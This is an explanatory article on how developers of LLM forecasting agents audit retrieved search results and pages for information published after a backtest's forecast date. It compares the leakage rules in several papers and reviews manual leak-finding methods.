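# Auditing retrieved documents for information from after the forecast date

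## Why a backtest's sources have to be checked

AI forecasting systems, usually built around a large language model, search the web for evidence and give a probability for a future event. Developers often test them on events that have already happened. The system has to forecast as if the date were earlier, but if a page it retrieves contains later information, it may simply look up the answer. A leakage audit is a check, after the test, for later information in the pages and search results the system received.

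### Questions, resolutions and backtests

A forecasting question is a request for the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. It comes with resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. The question resolves when someone applies those rules and records the outcome. For example, a 2025 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus included a question on whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, and it resolved No.

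The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to give it unresolved questions and wait. Metaculus runs a live benchmark of this kind, FutureEval, and presents it as resistant to contamination because nobody knows the answers yet (Metaculus, 2026). But the wait can last months or years, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out. Live tests also tend to be small. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs that the team ran every night for a week on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Only 64 of those markets had closed a few days later. For their test on past events, the team took 322 resolved markets and asked the system about each one as of five different dates, which gave them 1,610 questions at once.

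The second kind of test is a backtest, in which the system forecasts events whose outcomes the evaluator already knows. The evaluator picks a forecast date, which papers often call the cutoff, and the system may not use anything that became known later. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used the day each question opened, while *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used the day before each question resolved. Backtests produce scores quickly. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports running a system five times on each of 400 questions in one to three hours, for roughly $250. A developer can then change one instruction and run the same questions again.

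Backtesting has long been used in finance, where it is fairly easy to do honestly. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, gives the example of a rule that treats companies as undervalued when they cost less than ten times last year's earnings. The rule can be tested on a table of past prices and earnings, which the tester can cut off at any date. A language model is harder to restrict to information from before a given date, because its training includes a great deal of information about the world that can't be removed on request.

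Developers therefore rely on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends according to the company that made it. With web access off, a model whose knowledge cutoff is July 2025 should not be able to name the winner of New York's mayoral election that November, so it can still try to forecast the result. Ma and colleagues turn this into a rule, and admit a question for a given model only if

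knowledge cutoff ≤ forecast date < resolution date.

A model may have learned some outcomes from after its stated cutoff, since these cutoffs are not guarantees, and checking retrieved documents cannot detect this. Web search is the more immediate problem. As FutureSearch observes, any serious forecaster would read about the candidates, and pages now online show who won.

### One question, from query to score

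The WorldAtlas question shows how documents enter a forecast. Murphy's system is an agent, meaning a language model that repeatedly picks an action, such as a search, and receives the result, for at most ten steps. It keeps a running probability, which started at 50% in one of five separate attempts at this question.

The agent first searched for the old and new names of the gulf. The model wrote only the query. The software around it sent the query to the Brave search engine with a date filter, which limits results to pages dated before a given day. Brave returns up to ten results, each with short extracts called snippets. A second language model then discards results whose content appears to date from after the forecast date. The agent sees the remaining snippets and can request a summary of the full text of any promising page.

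That first search turned up doubts about renaming attempts in general, and the agent lowered its probability to 5%. Next the agent requested a WorldAtlas page directly by its address. After learning that President Trump had signed an order renaming the gulf and that Google Maps had changed its label, the agent raised its probability to 65%. Several more searches were inconclusive. A late one indicated that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which someone has to redraw by hand, and the agent submitted 28%.

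A search engine's date filter doesn't apply when an agent requests a page by its address, so Murphy blocks a list of sites likely to carry the outcome, including prediction markets. But in this attempt, the agent directly requested a page on the site whose maps the question was about. Nothing in the published trace suggests that the page gave the answer away, and an agent that had seen the answer would be unlikely to have stayed around 65% for seven steps. Only the saved text of the page could show whether it contained the answer.

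Scoring comes last. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 standing for yes and 0 for no. Two possible forecasts on this question would score as follows:

- 28%: (0.28 − 0)² = 0.0784
- 2%: (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004

The agent submitted the 28% forecast. The 2% forecast is the lowest that Murphy's submission tool accepts, and roughly what an agent would submit after reading that the maps had not changed by July. A system's Brier score is the average of its scores on all questions. Zero is perfect, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. You can't tell from the score alone whether a very good forecast came from judgment or from a page written after the event.

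### Why a page's date is not enough

Date filters can fail to keep facts from after the forecast date out of search results. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, will reach $190 by December 2024, with a forecast date in July 2024. The price did cross $190 that December. Even an innocuous search for "Google stock price analysis" might return an article that states the outcome, despite an instruction to the search service to return nothing published after July.

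Information from after the forecast date can reach a model even when the model isn't trying to cheat and the search engine's date filter is working as designed. The filter uses one date per page, but a page may contain text from many dates. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* that search engines estimate this date from signs such as when the page was created and when it was first indexed. The relevant sentence may have been written on a different day. Their example is Yahoo Finance's page of historical prices for Apple shares. Its address and indexed date stay the same, but its table runs up to the day the reader opens it, so a filter set to last year lets through a page that includes this year's prices. Later information can get onto an old page in several other ways, and the filter misses it for the same reason.

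One solution is to save web pages in advance. FutureSearch collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question at the time of the forecast, and its agents later search only that store. This is probably the safest arrangement for page content, but someone has to choose what to save before knowing what future agents will search for, and testing models with later knowledge cutoffs requires new questions and new collections. Chai and colleagues also object that a frozen store is a poor imitation of the live web, where the finished system will have to work. Many developers therefore still search the live web and try to filter out later information.

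### The date filter, the leakage filter and the audit

Three safeguards are common in this literature and easy to confuse. Ma and colleagues use all three, so their setup is a convenient example of how they differ.

Their system filters results by date during the search. The model controls only the wording of the query, and the surrounding software adds the latest permitted date, so the model cannot change that date.

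The leakage filter screens search results before the forecasting model reads them. A separate language model receives each result's title, address, publication date and text, along with the forecast date, and keeps or drops the result. It is instructed to drop anything doubtful. The filter removes the whole result, including its title, because a headline alone can reveal an outcome.

The leakage audit comes after the forecasts have been made and cannot repair them. The evaluator can use it to learn how much information from after the forecast date the model received, then report a leakage rate or drop the suspect forecasts and recompute the score. For their audit, Ma and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed both filters, had another language model label each one, and had people check some of the labels.

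The papers' terminology adds to the confusion. Ma and colleagues at one point call their leakage filter's work a "content-level audit". The Agentic Time Machine, despite its name, is a leakage filter placed over the live web. The important distinction is whether a check came before or after the model read the material.

In a comparison on four models, the leakage filter of Ma and colleagues kept 40 to 43% of the search results. This doesn't mean that more than half of the results had leaked, because the filter also removed announcements of scheduled events and speculation about later dates, much of which a forecaster could legitimately have read at the time. What a filter discards depends on how cautious its instructions are. An audit measures the leakage that remains after filtering, though its result depends on what the auditor counts as a leak.

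### What a run has to record

An audit is possible only if the run kept the right records. Taken together, the published setups suggest this list:

- every search query, with the date limit that the software attached to it;
- every result as the model received it, including any summary that the search service wrote itself;
- the publication date that the search engine gave for each result;
- the leakage filter's verdict on each result, with its reason;
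- the text of every page that the agent fetched directly by address;
- the model's reasoning and its final forecast, next to the question, the forecast date and the resolution date.

An auditor needs each page as the model received it. An auditor who has only a list of addresses must fetch the pages again, and they may have changed since the run. A page that was clean may now contain the outcome, or a sidebar that revealed it may be gone. Ma and colleagues had a similar problem. They had not kept the raw search results from some of their earlier runs, so for the four-model comparison they had to send the recorded queries again and use whatever came back.

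An audit should also cover the model's reasoning, because it can expose a leak that is easy to miss in a long page. Alur and colleagues instruct a language model to look for, among other things, past-tense statements about events after the forecast date. Murphy rechecks the saved searches and page requests and scans the reasoning for facts that the model should not have had.

### What rests on these tests

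The best-known claims about AI forecasting compare it with superforecasters, the few people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments over long periods. Alur and colleagues reported in 2025, based on a backtest, that their system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a widely used benchmark, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110.

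About seven leaked answers could produce a gap of that size. An average difference of 0.0034 adds up to about 1.7 points over 498 questions, and looking up the answer to a question on which an honest forecaster would have said 50% lowers the total Brier score by nearly 0.25 points. Overturning the claim of parity would take more lookups than that. Alur and colleagues audited their search results and concluded that leaks had not materially changed the score. Their small live test also favored the system, with a Brier score of 0.1002 against 0.1111 for the market prices, but 64 questions were too few to establish which was more accurate.

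The evidence for AI forecasters no longer comes only from backtests. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a live contest, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and an analysis that July by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter piece by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, accepts that the systems now perform close to human level but likens the tournament results to exhibition matches.

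Backtests still shape the systems that enter those contests. The same Hindustan Times article describes startups that rerun their bots on past events to see which changes in instructions or data would have improved the forecasts. If the source material contains information from after the forecast date, the version that scores highest may just be the one that was better at finding it.

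## What counts as a leaked document

An auditor who has the full record of a run still has to decide which pages count as leaked. Some are easy to classify, such as a report of an election result when the forecast date was the day before the vote. Harder cases include a copyright notice with next year's date, a list of upcoming fixtures, and a newspaper prediction that turned out to be right. The teams that have published audits use different rules for such pages, so one team may count a page as leaked when another does not.

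### Later, relevant and decisive

The rules differ mainly in how they combine three properties: whether a page contains information from after the forecast date, whether that information is relevant (it would change a reasonable forecaster's probability), and whether it is decisive (it settles the answer).

One question El Lahib and colleagues used was whether another state would join NATO before 2024. It opened on November 18, 2021 and resolved yes on April 4, 2023, when Finland joined. Suppose the forecast date is the opening day. A "Copyright 2024" footer dates from after the forecast date but is irrelevant to the question. News of Finland's application in May 2022 is also later, and it is relevant, but it doesn't settle the question because applications can stall. A list of NATO members that includes Finland reveals the answer.

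An auditor can often tell from a date in the text that a page is from after the forecast date. The auditor must know the question to judge whether the page bears on it, and may also need to know the subject to judge whether the page settles it. Chai and colleagues describe a question about which film would be the latest number one on Box Office Mojo's weekly chart on March 19, 2026. One search result put the film *Hoppers* first for the weekend of March 13 to 15. Only a reader who knows that the weekly chart reflects the previous weekend could tell that this gives the answer, and their filter let the result through.

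Ideally, an auditor would check whether the system could have retrieved this page, with this text, on the forecast date. Chai and colleagues start from this definition but abandon it as impractical, because auditors usually can't answer that question for a page on the live web. All the rules in use are substitutes for this simpler test.

### The rules in use

The most detailed rule is the severity scale of El Lahib and colleagues. A judge, which here means a language model that labels documents, gives each page a score from 0 to 4. The judge is answer-aware, meaning that it sees how the question resolved. The prompt explains the scores with an invented question, asked in January 2021, about whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024:

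- 0: the page has no later information, or none that bears on the question. "Copyright 2024" scores 0.
- 1: the information is on topic but no help. In 2024 the treaty's secretariat renamed a working group.
- 2: the information is a weak signal. In 2023 country X joined a related initiative.
- 3: the information is a major signal, or settles part of the question. In 2023 X's parliament introduced a ratification bill.
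- 4: the information gives the answer, either outright or by a calculation that leaves no doubt. The official registry lists X as having ratified and describes Y as ineligible.

A page gets the highest score that anything on it earns. A page that reported only X's ratification would get a 3, because the question is about both countries.

A document can also score up to 3 for what it omits. If a complete timeline of ratifications through 2024 doesn't mention Y, then Y probably never ratified. El Lahib and colleagues let the judge draw this inference only from clearly comprehensive or high-quality sources, and the cap stops it from treating an omission as proof. For the question "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?", which opened in October 2021, they found that the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 with no war in it. Most readers would conclude that the answer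 is no, but the page can't score 4. Counting only the 4s will therefore miss some pages that effectively give the answer away, most likely on questions where the event never happened and few pages had reason to mention it.

They define later information broadly, as any event, data point or entity that did not exist, or was not public knowledge, before the forecast date, including old secrets that came out afterwards. The judge also gives a separate yes or no for whether the page contains any such information, so a page whose only later information is a copyright line can get a yes and a score of 0. Any rate calculated from the scores depends heavily on the threshold chosen. On Google, 98.5% of questions had at least one page that scored 1 or more, and 41% had one that scored 4.

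Chai and colleagues count a page as leaked if it fails either of two tests. A page fails the answer test if it states or strongly implies the outcome, whatever its date. It fails the date test if it contains any time signal later than the question's date, such as a publication date, an update or the date of an event in the text, even if it doesn't reveal the outcome. In their example, the question is dated January 17, 2026 and is about a football match between Coventry and Leicester. A result titled "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" fails the answer test, and a post-match interview from January 19 fails the date test.

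Their prompts are more lenient than this. The prompt for search results allows previews, speculation and background from within the permitted period, as long as they don't resolve the question. The prompt for full pages treats a page with a missing or uncertain date as safe unless its text gives away the answer.

Ma and colleagues' leakage filter instead drops uncertain cases, along with anything about later events, including schedules and speculation. Their audit rule is looser and counts a result as leaked only if it states an actual event or outcome from after the forecast date. Schedules, predictions and speculation don't count. A list of upcoming fixtures that gets through the filter is therefore a filtering error, but not a leak under the audit rule.

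Neither rule depends on whether the information is relevant to the question. For example, a cricket score from the following week counts as a leak even if the question is about interest rates.

The audit rule of Ma and colleagues also has a gap, because reviewers date a fact by when the event took place. Suppose the forecast date is August 1, and a page updated later that month gives the inflation rate for July. The figure is about July, but nobody had published it by August 1. El Lahib and colleagues' definition clearly covers it, but the page could pass the audit rule, read literally. Ma and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they say elsewhere that forecasting an outcome that is settled but not yet public is still legitimate. An auditor who adopts their rule would do better to date each fact by when it became public.

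Alur and colleagues use a yes/no flag, which they describe more broadly in the body of their report than in the appendix. In the body, the judge flags evidence that implies knowledge from beyond the forecast date. In the appendix prompt, the judge is given the forecaster's reasoning, data and probability, along with the correct answer, and looks for clear evidence that the forecaster knew the outcome. Strong forecasting from available information doesn't count. This is closer to checking the forecast than checking individual pages.

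One of their examples falls between the two descriptions. A search about shares in the company Tapestry, with a date limit of July 21, 2024, returned a price from July 2025. That price is certainly information from after the limit, but if the question was whether the shares would rise over the following month, it only hints at the answer. A judge could defend either label, because the prompt lists information from after the resolution as a warning sign, but its final instruction is to flag only clear evidence of knowing the outcome.

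Murphy's leakage filter ignores a page's publication date and treats the page as leaked if its text describes a specific event that someone observed after the forecast date. A page can mention a later date and still be clean if the date is part of a schedule or a generic reference. Tense is a useful clue. For example, if a climb was due to take place after the forecast date, the words "the climb was postponed" are enough to drop the page.

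### Five hard cases

The differences matter most for pages that mention a later date without reporting much, or that come close to the answer without being late. Five cases separate the rules:

- Schedule: a page from before the forecast date says when a later event will take place, such as a central bank meeting.
- Earlier forecast: two days before the Academy announced its Oscar nominations in January 2026, *Variety* published its final predictions. They included the film *Bugonia* for Best Picture, and the question was whether it would get that nomination. It did.
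- Dijon: a page about typical June weather in the French city contains a phrase like "What's the weather like in Dijon in June 2025?" The forecast date is in March 2025.
- Ethiopia: a page with an update on the conflict from August 2024 has a link titled "Ethiopia situation update (30 April 2025)". The forecast date is April 27, 2025.
- Monaco: a report from June 7, 2026 names the top three drivers in the Monaco Grand Prix. June 7 is also the last permitted day.

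The table gives the label each rule produces. The papers themselves report the label for *Variety* under Chai and colleagues' tests, the labels for Dijon and Ethiopia under Murphy's rule, and the labels for Monaco under Ma and colleagues' rules. The other labels follow from the wording of the rules, and some are debatable.

| Rule | A page is leaked if it has | Schedule | Earlier forecast | Dijon | Ethiopia | Monaco |
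|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Lahib and colleagues, scale | later information, scored 0 to 4 by how much it gives away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 4, if June 7 counts as later |
| Chai and colleagues, two tests | the answer, or any later time signal | Unclear | Leaked | Unclear | Leaked | Leaked |
| Ma and colleagues, audit | a realized fact from after the last permitted day | Clean | Clean | Clean | Probably clean | Clean |
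| Ma and colleagues, filter | an event, schedule or speculation tied to a later date, or anything doubtful | Leaked | Leaked | Probably leaked | Probably leaked | Clean |
| Alur and colleagues, flag | clear evidence of knowing the outcome | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean | Probably leaked |
| Murphy, observed events | a description of a specific event after the forecast date | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean | Clean |

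Schedules are usually harmless, and a forecaster who doesn't know when a vote will take place is at a disadvantage. But if a match was rescheduled after the forecast date, a calendar page showing the new day contains later information. The definition of El Lahib and colleagues covers this case, but a judge would have to know the old schedule to notice the change. A rule that permits all schedules would allow the page.

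Chai and colleagues report that their filter removed the *Variety* article for strongly implying the nomination. They call this a hard case but count the removal as an error. They argue that wrongly removing an article does little damage, since the agent ran more searches and found similar predictions from other outlets. That argument depends on the filter letting the other articles through, as it did here.

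A more serious objection to applying the answer test to predictions is that the filter is given the answer and removed the article because its prediction matched the outcome. If the Academy had passed over *Bugonia*, the same article would have pointed to the wrong answer, and the test would have given no reason to remove it. Over many questions, such a filter could remove the predictions that came true and leave the ones that didn't, so the agent would see worse evidence than a forecaster had at the time. Ma and colleagues similarly object that a filter given the answer may discard valid evidence pointing to it.

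Ma and colleagues' own treatment of predictions seems more sensible. For a question about the 2026 Champions League finalists, one model relied partly on a forecast from the sports data company Opta, which favored Arsenal and Bayern Munich. They regard the forecast as permissible evidence. The finalists were Arsenal and Paris Saint-Germain, so the model got one team right. A prediction made before the event can mislead, and deciding how far to trust it is part of forecasting.

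The two language models that Murphy used for filtering and auditing disagreed about the Dijon and Ethiopia pages. The filtering model dropped the Dijon page as a description of the weather in June 2025, while the auditing model classified it as general information about the climate. Only the auditing model flagged the Ethiopia page. Murphy considers both pages clean because neither describes anything that happened after the forecast date.

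That seems right for Dijon, since anyone could have written about the coming June in March. The Ethiopia link is different, because a situation update dated April 30 is unlikely to have been online on April 27. The link reveals nothing about the conflict, but it is good evidence that the page changed after the forecast date, and other parts of the page may have changed too. An auditor who only marks the page as clean loses that evidence. With the scheme of El Lahib and colleagues, the auditor can record it by entering yes for later information alongside a score of 0 or 1.

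The best rule depends on whether the auditor wants to test a filter or find out whether leaks could have improved the forecasts, and a single yes/no label can't serve both purposes. To test a date filter or a leakage filter, it makes sense to count every later fact, because even an irrelevant one got past the filter. Under this rule, the judge also doesn't have to understand the question. For the second purpose, the auditor needs to know how relevant and decisive the later facts are, since a later copyright notice, for example, wouldn't change a forecast.

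### Which day is the limit

Every rule also depends on the forecast date, which acts as the boundary day. El Lahib and colleagues set it at the day the question opened, and Ma and colleagues at the day before resolution. The other audits set it as follows:

- Murphy uses the day the forecasts were due, which is the same for a whole round of questions.
- Chai and colleagues, in at least one case, also used the day before: the limit was January 22, 2026 for a question about the Nikkei share index at the close of January 23.
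- Alur and colleagues, in their set of prediction-market questions, count back from the day the market closed. If a market was open for more than 91 days, they asked about it as of 1, 7, 30, 60 and 90 days before the close.

In the NATO question, the choice of boundary determines whether the report of Finland's application is a leak. If the boundary is the opening day, more than 16 months of news before Finland joined counts as later information. The report would probably score 3, a major leak, like the ratification bill in the invented example. If the boundary is the day before resolution, the same report is no leak at all, since it is ordinary background that any forecaster should have read.

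In the setup of Alur and colleagues, a news story published 45 days before a market closes comes after the forecast date for the 90-day and 60-day versions of the question, but is legitimate evidence for the other three versions of the same question.

Decisiveness can vary in the same way. Murphy used some questions that ask whether a number, such as a share price, will be above its starting value 7, 30 and 90 days after the forecasts were due. A page that gives the price on the seventh day is later information for all three resolution dates. It settles the outcome for the first date but is only a hint about the others, so an auditor who scores severity would have to score it separately for each date.

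An earlier boundary exposes a backtest to more leaks, because more of the information now online dates from after it. It also makes forecasting harder, because the system has to look further ahead. Leak rates from two audits are hard to compare if one set the boundary at the day the question opened and the other at the day before it resolved, even if the judges followed the same instructions.

A late boundary has a different weakness. It can admit reports of the result, as happened with the Monaco question. The recorded resolution date was June 8, 2026, so Ma and colleagues permitted material through June 7, but a report with the result came out that day. In the attempt that Ma and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on its low reasoning setting made two searches, the second for the Monaco results. It found the report and named all three drivers correctly, and its other two attempts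 were also right. On the default setting, the model answered without searching in the attempt they describe, and it chose the same three wrong drivers in every attempt.

Under the audit rule this was not a leak, because the report came from a permitted day, but the answer was still looked up rather than forecast. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and keep the question in their results, because removing questions after seeing the answers would change the set they are scoring. They also point to the missing check, which is to compare the date the outcome first became public with the recorded resolution date. An evaluator can do this, and drop or redate the question, before any model makes a forecast.

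Even with a fixed boundary date, it can be unclear whether information from that day counts as a leak. Murphy permits material from the boundary day, as do Ma and colleagues. El Lahib and colleagues define later information as what was not public "prior to" the date, which would make news from that day a leak. But elsewhere in the same prompt, they tell the judge to look for information that originates after the date. This rarely matters when the boundary is the opening day, because the outcome is usually months away. For a question like the one about Monaco, it would determine whether a page that names the winners scores 0 or 4.

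## What reading the sources by hand has found

Before audits had rules for labeling leaked pages, critics of AI forecasting papers found them by running date-limited searches and reading the pages that came up. Their examples show how later information gets past a date filter, but very few people have counted leaks by hand.

### The 2024 dispute

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the team wrote that the bot did about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters and was in that sense superhuman. They based this on a backtest of 177 Metaculus questions, in which the bot was 87.7% accurate and the crowd was 87.0% accurate. The team had limited the bot to articles published before a certain date, and wrote that this ensured a valid comparison.

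A reader named Habryka tested the date limit on Google searches and reported the result in the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming*. One question in the backtest was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024. Habryka searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a date limit of October 1, 2023. Google dated the first result August 11, 2022, but the article contained updates from April 19, 2024.

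Habryka also read the bot's code, which looked for a publication date in each page's metadata (labels that a site adds for software to read). The article's label gave the 2022 date too, so this check would have let it through. Habryka later added a correction, prompted by another reader, that the code did look for labels showing when an article was last updated, but still doubted that such labels were reliable.

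The technical report had mentioned only the search engine's date limit. One of its authors replied that the team had been more rigorous about leaks than critics assumed, and Paleka and colleagues later credited the team with a filter that discarded articles containing obvious later information. So Habryka had shown that Google could return such a page, but not that the bot ever read one. To check, someone would have had to read the saved search results for the 177 questions, and neither side presented such a review.

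In the most damaging test, which didn't involve reading pages, Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier forecasting paper, ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. Halawi also pointed out that GPT-4o knew who had become Speaker of the US House at the end of October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question in the dataset. Because Halawi reused the bot's retrieval code, search leaks could have helped the bot on the new questions too. The worse result is therefore weak evidence about search leaks, and may reflect the model's memory or a harder set of questions.

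The same month, FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticized this report and three other papers. The company disclosed a conflict of interest, since simple bots that forecast at a superhuman level would make much of its work obsolete. Its staff read the papers and some sample reasoning traces, but did not count leaked pages. Their main objection about leaks was to a paper by Hsieh and colleagues, which compared crowd forecasts from April 15, 2024 with model forecasts made at an unspecified later date. That paper relied on Google's date range to keep out later news. FutureSearch called the date range unreliable but did not identify a leaked page that the system had read.

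In the sample traces, the agents seemed to have too little information rather than too much. In the trace from Hsieh and colleagues, the agent failed to find relevant data, so it made up base rates (how often similar events had happened before) and ran simulations on invented numbers. An example search in Halawi's own paper returned YouTube links and posts by random Twitter users. FutureSearch also made mistakes, and within days it withdrew one claim about the Center for AI Safety's method and clarified another about a different paper.

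Whether leaks contaminated FiveThirtyNine's search results was never fully settled. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of the field, still describes contamination as "plausible".

### Later facts under earlier dates

Paleka and colleagues collected more examples in 2025. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result, dated January 14, prominently mentioned the prize, which was not announced until October. In a search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020, the first result had the wrong date and contained later information. In other searches, later events seemed to have affected which pages ranked highly, though the pages themselves may have been old.

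They also describe a leak from finance that is much harder to see. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many data services do not show the original figures. A table may therefore list 1999 earnings that nobody had seen until 2002, and a reader who scans the page for late dates will find nothing wrong.

Alur and colleagues read responses from two commercial search services and sorted the leaks they found by hand into two kinds. One kind comes from live data feeds. For example, the later Tapestry share price, about $108.72, came from a widget, a small panel showing current data, on the stock site TipRanks. In its own summary, the search service also used that price to infer that the price a year earlier, on the date limit, was probably lower but close to analyst forecasts of around $91.82.

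The other kind comes from pages that people keep editing. For a question about whether the chess player Arjun Erigaisi would keep his current rating, the search had a date limit of July 21, 2024. According to the response, he had passed a rating of 2800 in December 2024 and finished tenth in a 2025 tournament. The service had used the current version of his Wikipedia article.

The team then blocked some of the worst pages, including Wikipedia articles about chess players, historical weather for French cities and share-price histories. This list reflects the questions in ForecastBench, many of which, as Paleka and colleagues document, follow fixed templates about chess ratings, temperatures at French weather stations and share prices. For questions about wars or elections, the worst pages would probably be different, and a blocklist copied from this audit would miss them.

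### Four routes past a date filter

El Lahib and colleagues describe four routes, each with an example from their own searches. The simplest is an updated page. One of their questions, opened on November 11, 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The leak happened in stages:

1. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, published a database of North Korean missile launches in 2017.
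2. Its staff kept adding launches to the same page through 2023.
3. The search software asked for pages from before November 11, 2021, and the search engine returned the database, presumably because of its original date.
4. The software downloaded the current version, which included two further years of launches.

Related-article boxes can reveal the answer even if the article itself is unchanged. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article about nuclear deterrence in East Asia from the Cipher Brief, a security news site. The article's own text contained nothing from after the forecast date, but a snippet in a box of related stories next to it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. The article's date was correct, so a better date filter would not have helped. An auditor who reads only the main text will miss the leak, but the forecasting model may receive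 the whole page, including the box.

The third route is a wrong date on the page itself. For the NATO question, the search returned a tracker of candidates in the 2020 US election from the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank. The page listed its last update as 2020, but its text included Finland joining NATO in 2023 and facts from 2024. Some developers check a search engine's dates by extracting the date printed on each page. This page would have passed that check because its printed date was also wrong. It would also have been hard to catch by topic, since few people would expect a tracker of American candidates to reveal whether NATO had expanded.

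The last route is omission, where a page reveals the answer by what it leaves out. El Lahib and colleagues illustrate it with the CNN timeline that mentions no US-Iran war. A reader could infer the answer from that omission, but the page got through because the date filter failed. Its web address contains "2025/06", more than three years after the forecast date, so even a crude check of the address would have caught it.

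Omissions also require more care from a human reader than the other routes do. A timeline that stopped in 2021 would leave out a later war whether or not it happened, so the omission would reveal nothing. Before counting an omission as a leak, the reader has to establish when the list was last updated and whether it would have included the event.

### From examples to a count

The Center for AI Safety presented its date restriction as a guarantee, but one well-documented page is enough to show that Google's date limit can't provide one. Examples can also show which defenses would fail. The NATO page, for instance, is a good reason not to rely on printed dates.

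There is more disagreement about how far such examples discredit a published score. In a later post, FutureSearch argued that even the slightest hint from after the cutoff invalidates a backtest. Habryka thought that readers should basically dismiss the results unless the team had handled the problem in some way the report didn't mention. Paleka and colleagues were more cautious, and acknowledged that they had no proof that fixing the flaws would lower the reported performance. Their position seems right, because such examples give a developer a strong reason to audit a backtest but don't show how much the score would change.

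Published examples also can't establish how common leaks are, because people publish the searches that found one. Habryka's example is slightly better evidence than most because it came from the first search Habryka tried. If only one search in a hundred had a leaked page at the top, the first search would have been very unlikely to find one. But the topic was a developing conflict, and publishers often update such stories, so a similar search on a quieter topic might have found nothing.

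How much each route matters is just as unclear. Alur and colleagues say that pages updated after publication are the main source of leaks but give no breakdown, and El Lahib and colleagues don't report how many pages leaked by each route. A developer therefore can't tell from these papers whether removing related-article boxes would eliminate most leaks or hardly any.

### How to run a manual review

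Counting leaks requires a proper sample, drawn from everything the forecasting model received. Developers are used to looking elsewhere. In a Metaculus survey of people who built bots for a fall 2025 tournament, 66% of the winners reviewed material such as their bots' logs and biggest misses by hand. This is a good way to find bugs, and some winners caught errors in units and confused dates. But in a backtest, leaks are more likely to be behind the confident forecasts that turned out right, so a developer who reads only the misses will overlook most leaks.

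A random sample avoids this problem but may contain very few leaks. If 3% of pages have leaked, a reader who checks 100 random pages has about a 5% chance of finding none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Reviewers can add pages that a judge has flagged, as long as they record how many came from each group; otherwise the raw count will mislead. Alur and colleagues checked 502 search traces by hand and found 25 leaks, or 5%. But flagged results made up 16% of that sample and only about 5% of all search results, so the overall leak rate was probably lower.

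El Lahib and colleagues had people label 134 pages, with at least 19 at each level of their severity scale. This sample also can't be used to estimate a leak rate directly, because severe leaks are much rarer in ordinary search results. Both teams collected these labels mainly to check their judges.

The readers should work without seeing the judge's verdict. A verdict usually comes with a quotation and a reason, and a reader who finds the reason plausible may agree without reading the rest of the page. Alur and colleagues do not report how many readers they had or whether those readers could see the flags.

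Ideally, two people label every page separately and compare their labels only afterward. El Lahib and colleagues came close to this. Their two annotators labeled different pages, reviewed each other's labels, and discussed disagreements using the scoring rules until they agreed. But reviewing a label is easier than producing one, and this method can't measure how often two people working independently would have agreed. That figure matters because a judge can hardly be expected to match human labels more closely than people match each other.

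For each suspected leak, the readers should copy the exact sentence, note where it appeared on the page, and find out when the fact became public. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated captures of many web pages, so they can compare the last capture from before the forecast date with the text the model received. In the missile database, launches that appear in both versions are legitimate evidence, and any that happened after the forecast date are leaks.

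The older copy also shows what a forecaster could have read at the time. Paleka and colleagues note that the original version of an updated article may have pointed to the wrong outcome. A filter that discards the article also removes that misleading evidence, which can make the system look better than it is.

Archives have gaps, however. Suppose the forecast date is in June and the only captures are from March and September. A sentence that appears only in the September capture could have been added before or after the forecast date. Unless the sentence describes something that happened after that date, the readers should mark the page as uncertain.

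### Cost and hindsight

Reading every retrieved page is rarely realistic. El Lahib and colleagues retrieved 73,333 pages across two search engines. At three minutes a page, an optimistic rate for long articles, one person would need almost 3,700 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A second reader would double the total. A sample of 500 pages would take each reader about 25 hours, plus time to look up archived copies, which a small team can manage.

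Hindsight is harder to deal with than cost, because the readers usually know what happened. They may mistake a good prediction for a leak, or miss a real leak because the later fact now seems ordinary. Someone reading in 2026 could easily overlook Finland in a list of NATO members, although it would have been startling to see it there in November 2021.

Paleka and colleagues found the first problem while testing GPT-4o's memory. The model correctly gave November 15, 2023 as the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, which seemed to be after its training data ended. But in October the press had already discussed a possible visit, so they concluded that the model could have guessed the date.

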